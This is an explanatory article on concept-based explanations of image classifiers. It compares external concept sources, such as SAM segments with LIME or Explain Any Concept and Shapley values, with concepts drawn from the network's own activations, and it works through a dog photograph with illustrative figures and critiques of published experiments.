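# Choosing concepts to explain an image classifier: from external models or from the network itself

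## What a concept explanation is and where its concepts come from

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Engineers choose the labels and the training images, but nobody writes the rules that lead from pixels to label, and reading the network's millions of parameters does not reveal them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to recover some of those rules in a form people can use. A concept-based explanation does this by listing the recognisable things in a picture, such as a wheel, fur or snow, that moved the classifier towards or away from a label.

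Someone first has to choose which concepts an explanation can use. These can come from outside the classifier: from a second model that cuts pictures into objects, from labelled photographs, or from a vocabulary of words. They can also come from the numbers the classifier computes while classifying an image. The choice affects whether a reader recognises the concepts and whether they contributed to the prediction.

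Take a photograph of a dog with a ball on grass, which a classifier labels "golden retriever". (All figures for this photograph are illustrative.)

### From image to logit

The target classifier, whose predictions need explaining, works in two stages. An encoder turns the image into numbers called activations, and a head turns the activations into one score per label. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) writes the classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is the image, g the encoder and h the head. In ResNet-50, which is used throughout this literature, the encoder's last stage produces a 7-by-7 grid of locations with 2,048 numbers at each. The network then averages over the locations to get a single vector *a* of 2,048 numbers.

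If the cut between encoder and head falls just before the final layer, the head is very simple. Each label k has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, and its score, the logit, is

z_k = w_k · a + b_k.

Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the dog photograph has a logit of 8.5 for "golden retriever", 5.8 for "Labrador retriever" and 4.5 for "tennis ball", and much lower logits for all other labels. The probabilities are then about 92, 6 and 2 per cent. The network can also be cut at an earlier layer, but the head then contains more layers and is no longer a weighted sum.

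A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. The dot product of an image's activations with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, if an encoder had three outputs instead of 2,048, with activations a = (4, 1, 2) for the photograph, and the "golden retriever" weights were (1.5, 0.5, 1) with no constant, the logit would be 6 + 0.5 + 2 = 8.5. In this example, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents floppy ears. The dot product with v is 3.2 for the photograph's activations and 1.3 for the class weights. The product of these two numbers, 4.16, is the part of the logit that comes from the ears direction. The other 4.34 comes from activation at right angles to it. Representing a concept with one direction is a common assumption, but some methods give each concept several directions.

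### Where and what

The older kind of explanation is a heatmap over pixels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes one by covering random parts of the image many times, recording the probability the classifier gives the label each time, and averaging the masks weighted by those probabilities. A pixel is bright if the probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible. In one example, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of several sheep 26% for "sheep" and 17% for "cow", and the heatmap for "cow" was bright on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had few black sheep.

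The heatmap shows only which part of the image mattered. The researchers' guess that the network responded to colour is plausible, but a response to the animal's outline or the texture of its coat could have produced the same heatmap. *Concept-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), makes the general point that pixel importance shows where the information is, but not whether colour, texture or shape mattered. In the dog photograph, a bright patch over the animal's flank could mean golden colour, long hair, or simply "dog".

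A concept explanation is meant to show what a classifier found in an image. *CRAFT* opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed where the evidence lay but didn't explain the mistake. The concept explanation helps make sense of the error by returning two patterns, dirt and ski pants, with the training images that expressed them most strongly. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants while shovelling snow.

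There is some evidence that concept explanations help people. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment with images that contained both an object, such as a cab, and a written caption. The experimenters trained some classifiers to depend on the object and others to depend on the caption, then asked 50 online participants to work out which was which. With heatmaps, 52% answered correctly, barely better than chance. With importance scores for the two concepts, participants almost always answered correctly. The comparison somewhat favors the concept scores, because the question was about the same two concepts that the scores measured. In practice, users aren't given the right concepts in advance.

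### One prediction or a whole class

An instance-level explanation accounts for one prediction on one image, such as why the classifier labeled a particular photograph "golden retriever". A class-level explanation describes what matters for that label in general. Researchers often call these "local" and "global" explanations.

Chen and colleagues show how a class-level explanation can summarize explanations of single images. For a single image, one can measure whether the logit rises when the activations shift slightly in the direction of a concept. The class-level score is the share of images in the class for which it does. If a shift towards "grass" raises the logit in 70 of 100 golden retriever photographs, the score is 0.7. But the photograph with the ball may be among the other 30, and the score would then be misleading for that picture.

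Class-level explanations can also be computed without an image. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) explains a single prediction by splitting the image's logit into contributions from each concept, and explains a class by splitting the label's weight vector instead. A concept can have a large share of the weights but contribute nothing to the logit of an image in which it is absent. For example, *CRAFT* found concepts for "chain saw" that appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, but many photographs of chain saws contain no tree trunk.

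### Four decisions

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, divide automatic concept methods into two steps, extracting the concepts and then estimating how much each one matters. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) divides the work into choosing an internal representation, identifying concepts, and scoring their importance. A slightly finer division is useful for asking where concepts come from, because a method can use something outside the classifier for one step and the classifier itself for another.

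| Decision | An external answer | An internal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which regions or examples are candidates? | A segmentation model cuts out the dog, the ball and the lawn | The activations at each location of the encoder's grid |
| What groups them into one concept? | People collect photographs of balls | An algorithm groups pieces with similar activations |
| What is the concept's name? | A label or a list of words supplies "ball" | No name; the reader inspects the strongest examples |
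| How important is it? | How well "ball" predicts the correct label in the dataset | How much "ball" changes the target classifier's logit |

A measure of concept importance that never used the target classifier would describe only the dataset. So almost every method uses the classifier at least for this step, even if only by feeding it altered images and recording the output. Some methods query it a few times, then train a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates its output, and use that for the remaining measurements.

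Naming concepts, however, is hard to do using only the network, because activation vectors contain no words. People arrived at the six chain-saw concepts above by interpreting a set of image crops.

Published methods range from mostly external to mostly internal. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is near the external end. It takes its candidates from a segmentation model and hardly needs to group them, because each concept is one region of one image. Grobrügge and colleagues also use a segmentation model, but they group its regions by the target classifier's activations. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts from words, scores them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and then adjusts the scores until they reconstruct the encoder's activations. *CRAFT* is closer to the internal end because it cuts plain rectangular crops and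 finds the concepts by factorising the activations. "External" and "internal" describe only what a method mainly relies on and omit much of how it works.

### Faithfulness, understandability and completeness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the target classifier computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a formula. Let E(x) be the explanation of image x, s a surrogate that computes an output from the explanation alone, and d a measure of distance. Then

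Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d( f(x), s(E(x)) ) dx,

which in practice means an average over test images. The quantity is an error, so zero is perfect. It compares outputs, and two different computations can agree on their outputs, which makes a low error weaker evidence about the inner workings than the word "faithful" suggests. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the property at all.

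Understandability is how easily people recognise the concepts and follow the explanation, so only people can judge it. Grobrügge and colleagues, for example, highlighted a region in a test image and asked participants which of five concepts it belonged to, whether they recognised each concept, and what they would call it in a word or two.

Completeness is how much of the classifier's output the concept set accounts for. It comes in two main versions. One adds up contributions to the logit: in the three-number example the ears direction supplied 4.16 of 8.5, or 49%. The other, which Yeh and colleagues set out, looks at accuracy:

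completeness = (accuracy from concept scores alone − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of random guessing).

If the classifier is right on 80% of images, the best predictor built from the concept scores is right on 45%, and random guessing is right on 10%, then completeness is (45 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 0.5.

An explanation can be understandable but unfaithful to the network. In an example from *RISE*, a classifier may have learned to detect cows by the grass around them. An explanation that outlines the cow would then look right to people but be wrong about what the classifier uses. Comparing the explanation with human judgement cannot reveal this error, because the explanation matches what people look for in the image rather than what the network uses.

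It is also easy to construct an explanation that is faithful but not understandable. Kumar and Ahuja used the head's own weights as a reference point because the resulting explanation is faithful by definition, with zero error. But for a ResNet-50, the "concept" for golden retriever is then a direction made of 2,048 numbers, which nobody can recognise.

Completeness can also be high when the concepts mean nothing. Kumar and Ahuja drew concept vectors at random and, following an earlier completeness measure, trained a small network to recover the classifier's predictions from the concept scores. In one version of the test, this network picked the same top label as the classifier on 97.6% of images. Yeh and colleagues had already noted that scores along a random direction still carry information about the label, and that a flexible enough predictor can extract it.

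Relevant concepts do not necessarily form a complete set, either. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that receives several independent coin flips and reports whether the number of heads is odd. Each flip is a concept, and the full set has a completeness of 1. If one flip is removed, completeness falls to 0 because the remaining flips predict the answer no better than chance, even though each of them still affects it.

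### Insertion and deletion tests

The usual way to check an importance ranking is to remove or restore the ranked parts in order and measure how the classifier's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests for heatmaps. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks the probability of the label. The insertion test starts from an image with the content hidden and restores the pixels in the same order. In their *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, the deletion procedure repeatedly sets the next N pixels to zero and records the classifier's output until no pixels remain, then computes the area under the curve of output against fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so a smaller deletion area and a larger insertion area are better.

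Concept methods run the same loop on whole concepts. Suppose the concepts in the dog photograph are head, coat, grass and ball. One explanation ranks them in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Concepts removed | Probability, head first | Probability, ball first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.71 |

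Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of two neighbouring probabilities. The head-first ranking does better on the deletion test, with an area of 0.25 against 0.71 for the ball-first ranking. Its insertion area is also 0.71 if both tests hide parts of the image in the same way, because restoring head, coat, grass and ball then produces the same images as the ball-first deletion in reverse. Details vary between papers. For example, Grobrügge and colleagues plot accuracy over many images instead of the probability for one, and put the fraction of hidden pixels on the horizontal axis. Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to test a classifier on a photograph with a hole in it.

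### The dispute over the source

Sun and colleagues argue for external concepts. Earlier methods clustered image fragments by their activations, but they point out that such a cluster may mean nothing to a person. A segmentation model picks out objects such as a dog, a ball and a lawn, which need no interpreting. They also argue that a strictly faithful account of a network may be too obscure to use. The user study by Grobrügge and colleagues lends this some support. It included Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery, which takes its concepts from activations and accounts for the full logit by construction. Participants matched its concepts to the right region 31% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance, and found only half of them recognisable.

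The opposing worry is that concepts chosen from outside the network may misrepresent how it classifies images. Fel and colleagues warn in *CRAFT* that the concepts people understand may not be the ones a model uses to classify, and Kumar and Ahuja add that any fixed vocabulary can miss important parts of the computation. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that many methods assume in advance that a concept belongs to one class, covers a small area, and matches human expectations. For example, a golden retriever classifier might respond to a pattern spread over the whole lawn, or to one that fifty other breeds share, and an explanation limited to the concepts dog, ball and lawn could not describe either pattern.

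Concepts taken from a network's own activations may not explain its predictions. Activations contain information that the classifier's head may ignore, so an algorithm can summarise them well and still return concepts with little bearing on the label. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford, 2025) reports this problem in existing methods and addresses it by making the extraction step match the classifier's predictions as well as its activations. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) compared concepts from two external sources, a medical segmentation model and a vision-language model, by checking whether changes to the relevant part of an image changed each system's response to the concept. The segmentation model did better for lesions on several datasets, while the vision-language model was more consistent for blood vessels, so the origin of a concept did not by itself predict how far to trust it.

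## Using an external segmentation model to divide the image

A segmentation model divides the image into regions, called segments or masks, which should each cover one object or one part of an object. The target classifier does not affect their boundaries. An explanation method then hides some of the regions and uses the changes in the classifier's output to work out how much each region contributed to the label.

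### LIME and superpixels

This procedure is older than the models that can outline a dog. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016, and Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, set out how it treats an image. A simple algorithm first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. SLIC, a common choice, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. LIME then makes many copies of the image and, in each copy, paints over a random selection of patches with a flat colour such as black or the image's average. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches are still visible in the copy z. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear function g to the scores by minimising

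L = Σ π(z′) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²,

where f(z) is the probability of the label and the sum runs over the copies. The weight π(z′) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z′ and a list of all ones. D² is therefore just the number of hidden patches, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 1, a copy with one patch hidden counts 0.37 times as much as the intact image, and a copy with three hidden counts 0.05 times as much. The coefficient of each patch in g is its importance.

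The patches are the weak point. SLIC uses only colour and position, so it may split a golden retriever into a dozen pieces and join part of its coat to some dry grass. Sun and colleagues add that the right patch size is hard to choose, because larger patches are easier to read but less precise.

Many patches also make LIME unstable, because a new random set of copies can change the coefficients. Knab and colleagues repeated a stabilised variant of LIME eight times on 50 images. An average of 31.3 patches switched between counting for and against the label when the patches came from Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm, compared with 2.6 when they came from a modern segmentation model. Some of this gap arose because Quickshift produced more patches. The patches' order of importance was about equally stable with both methods.

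### Explain Any Concept: the cut and the surrogate

Explain Any Concept (EAC), the 2023 method of Sun and colleagues, still hides patches but changes how the image is divided and replaces the linear function. It divides the image with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. When a person clicks on a spot in a picture, SAM returns a mask of the object there. To divide a whole picture automatically, a program prompts SAM with a grid of points. Knab and colleagues, who also use SAM, set 32 points per side, or 1,024 in all. For the photograph of the dog with a ball on grass, suppose SAM returns separate segments for the dog, the ball and the grass. EAC does not need names for these segments and, unlike methods that cluster segments across images, does not match them with segments in other photographs.

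The next step is a surrogate that imitates the target classifier on this one image. Let m be a list of ones and zeros recording which segments are visible. The surrogate is

f′(m) = h(e(m)),

where h is the classifier's own final layer, copied and frozen, and e is a small network that turns the list m into the numbers h expects, 2,048 of them for a ResNet-50. To train e, EAC hides random selections of segments, records the probabilities the real classifier gives to each masked copy, and adjusts e until f′ gives similar ones. Sun and colleagues call this scheme per-input equivalence, because the surrogate only has to match the classifier on masked versions of a single picture. A new picture needs a new surrogate.

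They describe the trained part as a simple linear network. If e is strictly linear, it adds up one vector a_i for each visible segment plus a constant vector c, and the logit for label k becomes

z_k = w_k · c + b_k + Σ m_i (w_k · a_i),

with w_k and b_k taken from the classifier's final layer. Each segment then adds a fixed amount to the logit, and segments affect one another only through the softmax. LIME instead fits the probability itself as a sum. The two surrogates are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest, although EAC's has the advantage of weights that the target classifier actually uses.

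### The Shapley value

EAC measures importance with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the segments are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the probability of the label when only the segments in the set S are visible. For n segments, the value of segment i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

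where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The bracket on the right is the gain from revealing segment i when S is already visible. As *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains, the factorials ensure that every order of adding the players counts equally. So the same value comes from revealing the segments one at a time in every possible order and averaging the gains.

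The dog photograph has three segments: dog (D), ball (B) and grass (G). Suppose the classifier gives "golden retriever" these rounded probabilities, depending on which segments are visible: none 0.05, D 0.60, B 0.10, G 0.15, D and B 0.70, D and G 0.80, B and G 0.20, and all three 0.90. The three segments can appear in six orders.

| Order of revealing | Gain from dog | Gain from ball | Gain from grass |
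|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, G | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D, G, B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B, D, G | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B, G, D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| G, D, B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| G, B, D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

In every row the gains add up to 0.85, the difference in probability between the full image and the empty one, so the Shapley values do too. The coefficients of LIME's linear fit need not add up to this difference. With σ = 1 and the same eight probabilities, they are 0.66, 0.09 and 0.17, which add up to 0.92. The total is higher because LIME puts most weight on copies in which little is missing, and in this example each segment raises the probability more when the rest of the picture is visible.

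The values depend heavily on the cut. Suppose SAM had returned the dog and the grass as a single segment. Revealing it first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.80, a gain of 0.75, and revealing it after the ball raises it from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.775, and the ball keeps 0.075. Most readers would look at that segment, see a dog, and credit the dog with all of it. The grass supplied 0.15 of the 0.85, nearly a fifth, and the explanation no longer gives any sign of it. The arithmetic is still correct and the classifier hasn't changed. (The merged segment's value happens to equal the sum of its parts here, which is not true in general.)

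Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every combination of segments, which means 8 outputs for three segments and about a million for 20. EAC estimates the values by Monte Carlo sampling. For each segment, it draws K random sets of the other segments and averages the gain from adding the segment to each. This average approaches the Shapley value only if the sampler first picks the size of the set, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. Sun and colleagues use 50,000 samples. Explaining a single image took them about four minutes with EAC's surrogate and more than 24 hours with the original ResNet-50 in its place.

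Sampling can take more evaluations than the exact calculation. If the 50,000 samples are per segment, a picture with 20 segments needs 2 million evaluations, since each gain takes two, while the exact calculation needs 1.05 million. *LCE* (2024), a method for ultrasound scans that also uses Shapley values, limits the number of concepts so that it can compute the values exactly, without a surrogate.

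As its last step, EAC shows the user the set of segments with the highest total Shapley value and masks the rest. Taken literally, this rule selects every segment with a positive value, which in the dog photograph means all three. The individual values are therefore more informative than the masked picture.

### What the EAC experiments found

Sun and colleagues explained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared EAC with existing methods on the insertion and deletion tests. To give the other methods something larger than pixels to rank, they ran them on superpixels. The main results, as areas under the curve on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

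| Method | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | COCO insertion | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |
| CRAFT | 60.4 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 44.9 |

DeepLIFT passes differences in activation back through the network to the pixels, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear regression. EAC came first in all four columns, but its lead is mostly on insertion. On deletion, it beat DeepLIFT by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO. The paper names DeepLIFT as the runner-up on insertion, 8.2 and 5.2 points behind EAC, but its table shows LIME in second place on both datasets, 6.8 and 4.4 points behind. CRAFT was ranking superpixels here, so its low scores are weak evidence about the concepts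 it normally extracts from activations.

For the user study, the researchers recruited six graduate students in relevant fields and trained them for about 15 minutes. Three students looked at each of 200 images with eight explanations in random order, and each picked the explanation they found most understandable. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they chose EAC on 137 of those, or 74.5%. DeepLIFT came second with 13 images, or 7.1%, of which seven were from COCO and six from ImageNet. The paper's text reports only seven images, or 7.7%, for the second-best method, which is DeepLIFT's result on the 91 COCO images where the students agreed.

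EAC still leads after the correction. The larger limitation is that the students chose the picture that looked clearest to them. They will choose a clean outline of a train over scattered pixels whether or not the classifier relied on the train. They did not have to predict what the classifier would do next or find a fault in it.

### Separating the segments from the surrogate

EAC used SAM where the other methods used superpixels, and it also used a new surrogate. The main comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

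In their ablation of EAC, Sun and colleagues varied only the surrogate and kept the SAM segments throughout. On ImageNet insertion, the full surrogate scored 81.8, a linear surrogate 78.1, and the full surrogate without the classifier's final layer 50.4. The COCO scores were 87.1, 74.9 and 42.9. Copying the final layer clearly helped, perhaps because it leaves much less to fit from the same masked copies. The gain over a linear surrogate was smaller, and on deletion it was only 1.6 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on COCO. The linear surrogate was much faster, taking 31 to 131 seconds per image compared with 203 to 252 for the full surrogate.

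The paper's main experiments don't test the full EAC surrogate on superpixels. The closest available comparison is between the linear surrogate on SAM segments and LIME on superpixels. In that comparison, SAM is ahead by 1.5 points on ImageNet insertion and behind by 4.2 on COCO. Even this comparison is shaky, because EAC's own ImageNet deletion area is 23.8 in the main comparison and 12.5 in the ablation, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

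Knab and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the segments, because their method, DSEG-LIME, keeps LIME's linear surrogate and only replaces the superpixels with segments from SAM. They explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, another widely used classifier, on 100 images, and tuned four older segmentation algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high coefficients.

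Removing those segments changed the label on 72 of the 100 images with SAM, compared with 33 to 44 with the older algorithms. Keeping only those segments preserved the label on 77 images with SAM and on 68 to 79 with the others, so SAM had no clear advantage there. The SAM explanations covered 17% of the picture on average, compared with 12 to 15% for the others, and removing a larger area is more likely to change a label. But an extra 2% of the picture seems too little to explain the whole gap with SLIC, which changed the label on 39 images. In a version of the deletion test that stops once the label changes, lower scores are better. Plain LIME scored worse with SAM (1.12) than with SLIC (0.81), but three variants of LIME did better with SAM.

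Knab and colleagues also ran EAC on a ResNet with 50 images, which makes it possible to vary one part at a time:

| Method | Label survives when only the explanation is kept | Label changes when the explanation is removed | Share of image covered | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with SLIC superpixels | 21 | 18 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| LIME with SAM segments | 20 | 27 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| EAC (SAM segments, own surrogate) | 35 | 38 | 0.11 | 326.7 |

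Replacing SLIC with SAM improved one measure but not the other, and made the explanations more than 50% larger. Replacing LIME with EAC, while keeping SAM, improved both measures and made the explanations smaller. This suggests that EAC's results come more from how it assigns importance than from SAM. But the sample is small, and EAC differs from DSEG-LIME in other ways, such as using far more samples and not filtering out small segments. EAC also did badly on one measure, in which the researchers replaced the less relevant segments with a different background. The classifier kept the correct label on only 1 of the 50 images, compared with 10 for DSEG-LIME.

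Sun and colleagues say that EAC does not depend on a particular classifier, while Knab and colleagues count its inability to explain arbitrary models as a drawback. EAC needs a copy of the classifier's final layer. The owner of an ordinary classifier has this copy, but someone who can only send images to a company's server does not and would have to use LIME.

### Fur or outline

A more basic objection applies to every method in this family. Imagine two classifiers that give the dog photograph the same eight probabilities. One recognises golden retrievers by long golden fur and would give the same label to a fur rug. The other goes by the outline of the head and body and would accept a bronze statue. Every number in the Shapley calculation comes from those eight probabilities, so the dog segment receives 0.625 in both cases. More samples or a better surrogate would not help, because the fur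 and the outline belong to the same segment and disappear together. (A flat grey patch in the shape of a dog does leave some outline behind, so real classifiers might respond differently, but that is a side effect of the masking.)

A segment explanation therefore shares the heatmap's limit: it shows which region mattered, and the word "dog" comes from the reader.

SAM only draws the boundaries, while the importance of each segment still comes from the target classifier. If the classifier ignores the dog and relies on the lawn, hiding the dog will change the prediction little and the explanation will rate the lawn as important, however neatly SAM has outlined the dog. Knab and colleagues stress that their surrogate uses nothing from SAM except the segments. They also scrambled the classifier's parameters to see whether the explanations depended on them. The explanations then led to a different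 prediction on 74 of 100 images with SAM, and on 67 to 70 with the older algorithms, so SAM's segments did not make the explanations any less sensitive to the classifier.

This reply is correct but incomplete. An explanation can be faithful relative to the segmentation if it correctly reports how the classifier responds as these particular regions appear and disappear. EAC meets that standard only if its surrogate is accurate, since the Shapley values describe the surrogate's responses. Sun and colleagues did not report a comparison with values from the original ResNet-50, which they judged too slow to be practical. Even an explanation that is perfectly faithful in this sense does not separate the effect of the dog's fur from that of its outline. To do that, someone would have to change one and keep the other, for example by giving the dog a short, smooth coat, which is not possible by hiding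 regions.

### Segments within segments

A finer cut helps when the relevant texture covers only part of an object. SAM often returns both an object and its parts, such as a dog, its head and an ear, and DSEG-LIME arranges these in a tree. To decide whether one segment belongs inside another, it divides the area they share by the area of the smaller one. If an ear of 2,000 pixels lies wholly within a dog of 40,000, the result is 1, and the ear becomes a child of the dog. The steps are:

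1. SAM segments the whole image, and DSEG-LIME drops any segment smaller than 500 pixels.
2. It builds the tree and keeps only the top level, so that no two segments overlap.
3. It assigns each leftover area to the nearest segment.
4. LIME scores the segments.
5. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the highest-scoring segments into their children, and LIME scores the image again.

Knab and colleagues tried this on a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra. The classifier had no label for the hybrid, and its top prediction was "zebra", with a probability of 17%. The top-level explanation highlighted the whole animal, which fits a horse as well as a zebra. One level down, the explanation highlighted the areas with zebra-like patterns, and they concluded that the classifier had focused on those areas. The extra level gave a plausible answer about texture here because the stripes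 covered only parts of the body. The golden retriever has fur all over its body, so each part would still contain both coat and outline.

The more detailed explanations at the second level performed worse than those at the first. Removing the explanation changed the label on 45 of 100 images, compared with 72 at the first level, and keeping only the explanation preserved the label on 63 instead of 77. Processing time rose from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds. Some of the decline is expected, since a classifier can often recognise an object with one part missing, but users still have to choose between detail and sufficiency.

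People preferred the SAM segments. In a study of 87 participants, most of them recruited online, each person rated five explanations per image for 20 images on a scale of 1 to 5. The SAM version averaged 4.16 and received 1,042 of the 1,740 top ratings. The next best version, which used an older algorithm called Felzenszwalb, averaged 3.25. All five used the same LIME procedure, so this is better evidence than the EAC study that people like segments that follow objects. But participants were asked which picture best explained a label such as "airplane", and a good outline of an airplane would do that whatever classifier was being explained.

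### Segments from words

SAM does not name its segments. Its successor, SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. A user can also draw a box around an example. SAM 3 first estimates whether the concept is present anywhere in the image. It then scores how well each candidate region matches, assuming the concept is present, and multiplies the two scores. If "ball" has a presence score of 0.9 and a region has a match score of 0.8, the region's final score is 0.72. On LVIS, a benchmark with a large object vocabulary, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. On a high-end graphics processor, it takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects.

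For an explanation method such as EAC, this would give each segment a name and let the user decide what to ask about. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on lawns could request "grass" instead of depending on SAM to separate the grass from the dog, which would prevent the merged segment with a value of 0.775. But the explanation could only name what the user thought to ask for. The classifier still receives the rest of the image, so the method would need an extra segment for everything that no phrase covers.

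Carion and colleagues limit phrases to a noun with optional modifiers, because SAM 3 is not built for long descriptions or requests that require reasoning. They also point out that even short phrases can be ambiguous, since "mouse" may mean an animal or a computer device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. In an explanation, choosing one meaning over another would move credit from one segment to another. Phrases also don't separate a dog's fur from its outline, because asking for "golden fur" would return nearly the same pixels as asking for "dog", and hiding them would have nearly the same effect.

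A name is also useful only if it is correct. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether segmentation models reject phrases that are plausible but wrong. They used an image editor to alter one object, or its surroundings, in photographs from existing datasets, and people selected 2,146 reliable images from the 48,423 results. Each image is paired with a correct phrase, for which a model should outline the object, and a misleading phrase, for which it should return nothing.

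| Edit | Example | Correct phrase | Misleading phrase | SAM 3 accepts the misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New surface pattern | Suitcase painted like a giraffe | suitcase | giraffe | 10.3% |
| New surroundings | Teddy bear in snow | teddy bear | polar bear | 7.9% |
| New material | Airplane shape made of cloud | cloud | real airplane | 66.3% |

Across all the pictures, SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading phrases, and when it did, it nearly always outlined the edited object. A good outline is therefore no evidence that the name is right. Liang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's results, which lowered the overall rate to 13.5% and the rate for new materials to 29.2%, but raised the rate for new surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%. These figures may not apply to crowded scenes, since each picture contained a single edited object, or to ordinary photographs, which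 rarely show objects as unusual as an airplane made of cloud.

The pattern of errors still matters for explanations. SAM 3 mostly named familiar shapes correctly despite a misleading surface, but it often kept the old name when an object's material changed and its shape stayed the same. Both results would fit a model that names objects largely by their shape. If the target classifier relies on texture, SAM 3 could label a statue "dog" even though the classifier treats it quite differently from a dog. The importance score would still describe the classifier's response to that region, but the name would mislead the reader about what the region contained.

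### Images that SAM cuts badly

Sun and colleagues warn that EAC works best on the kinds of images that SAM handles well. Their preliminary trials suggested that SAM may do poorly on some other kinds, and they say that badly identified concepts can weaken the explanation. They hope that versions of SAM for specialised fields, such as medicine and remote sensing, will help. They also warn that a misleading concept in a medical explanation could misinform a doctor.

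SAM can fail to divide even an ordinary photograph. Knab and colleagues show a hermit crab barely visible against sand, where SAM returned the entire picture as one segment. A Shapley value would then assign all the credit to that segment, which is correct but doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. SLIC, which doesn't recognize objects, still divided the picture into pieces that LIME could at least rank.

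Specialised images can also distort the scores. *LCE* describes an ultrasound classifier that gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being a benign tumour, apparently because benign tumours look much like the black blocks used for masking. Shapley values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the full image and the fully masked one. If a real scan scores 98% for "benign", the values of its segments add up to only two percentage points, even if the classifier relied heavily on the lesion. Fixing this would require a different way of hiding the segments rather than better segments.

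## Using a predefined vocabulary of labelled images, text or dictionary elements

Hiding an image segment can remove a dog's fur and outline together, so we cannot tell which one the classifier relied on. A vocabulary can list "fur" and "dog shape" as separate concepts even though they occupy the same pixels. Researchers have defined such vocabularies with labelled photographs, words, and dictionaries of small image patterns. All three approaches fix the list of concepts before anyone examines the target classifier, and each needs its own method for connecting the list to the network.

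### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, defines a concept by example. To define "floppy ears", a user collects photographs that show them and a set of random photographs. The target classifier's encoder turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's flat boundary in activation space, pointing towards the activations of the floppy-ears photographs.

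TCAV then measures how the logit for class k responds when the activations of an image x shift slightly in that direction:

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the class-level score described earlier, the share of a class's images with a positive S_k(x).

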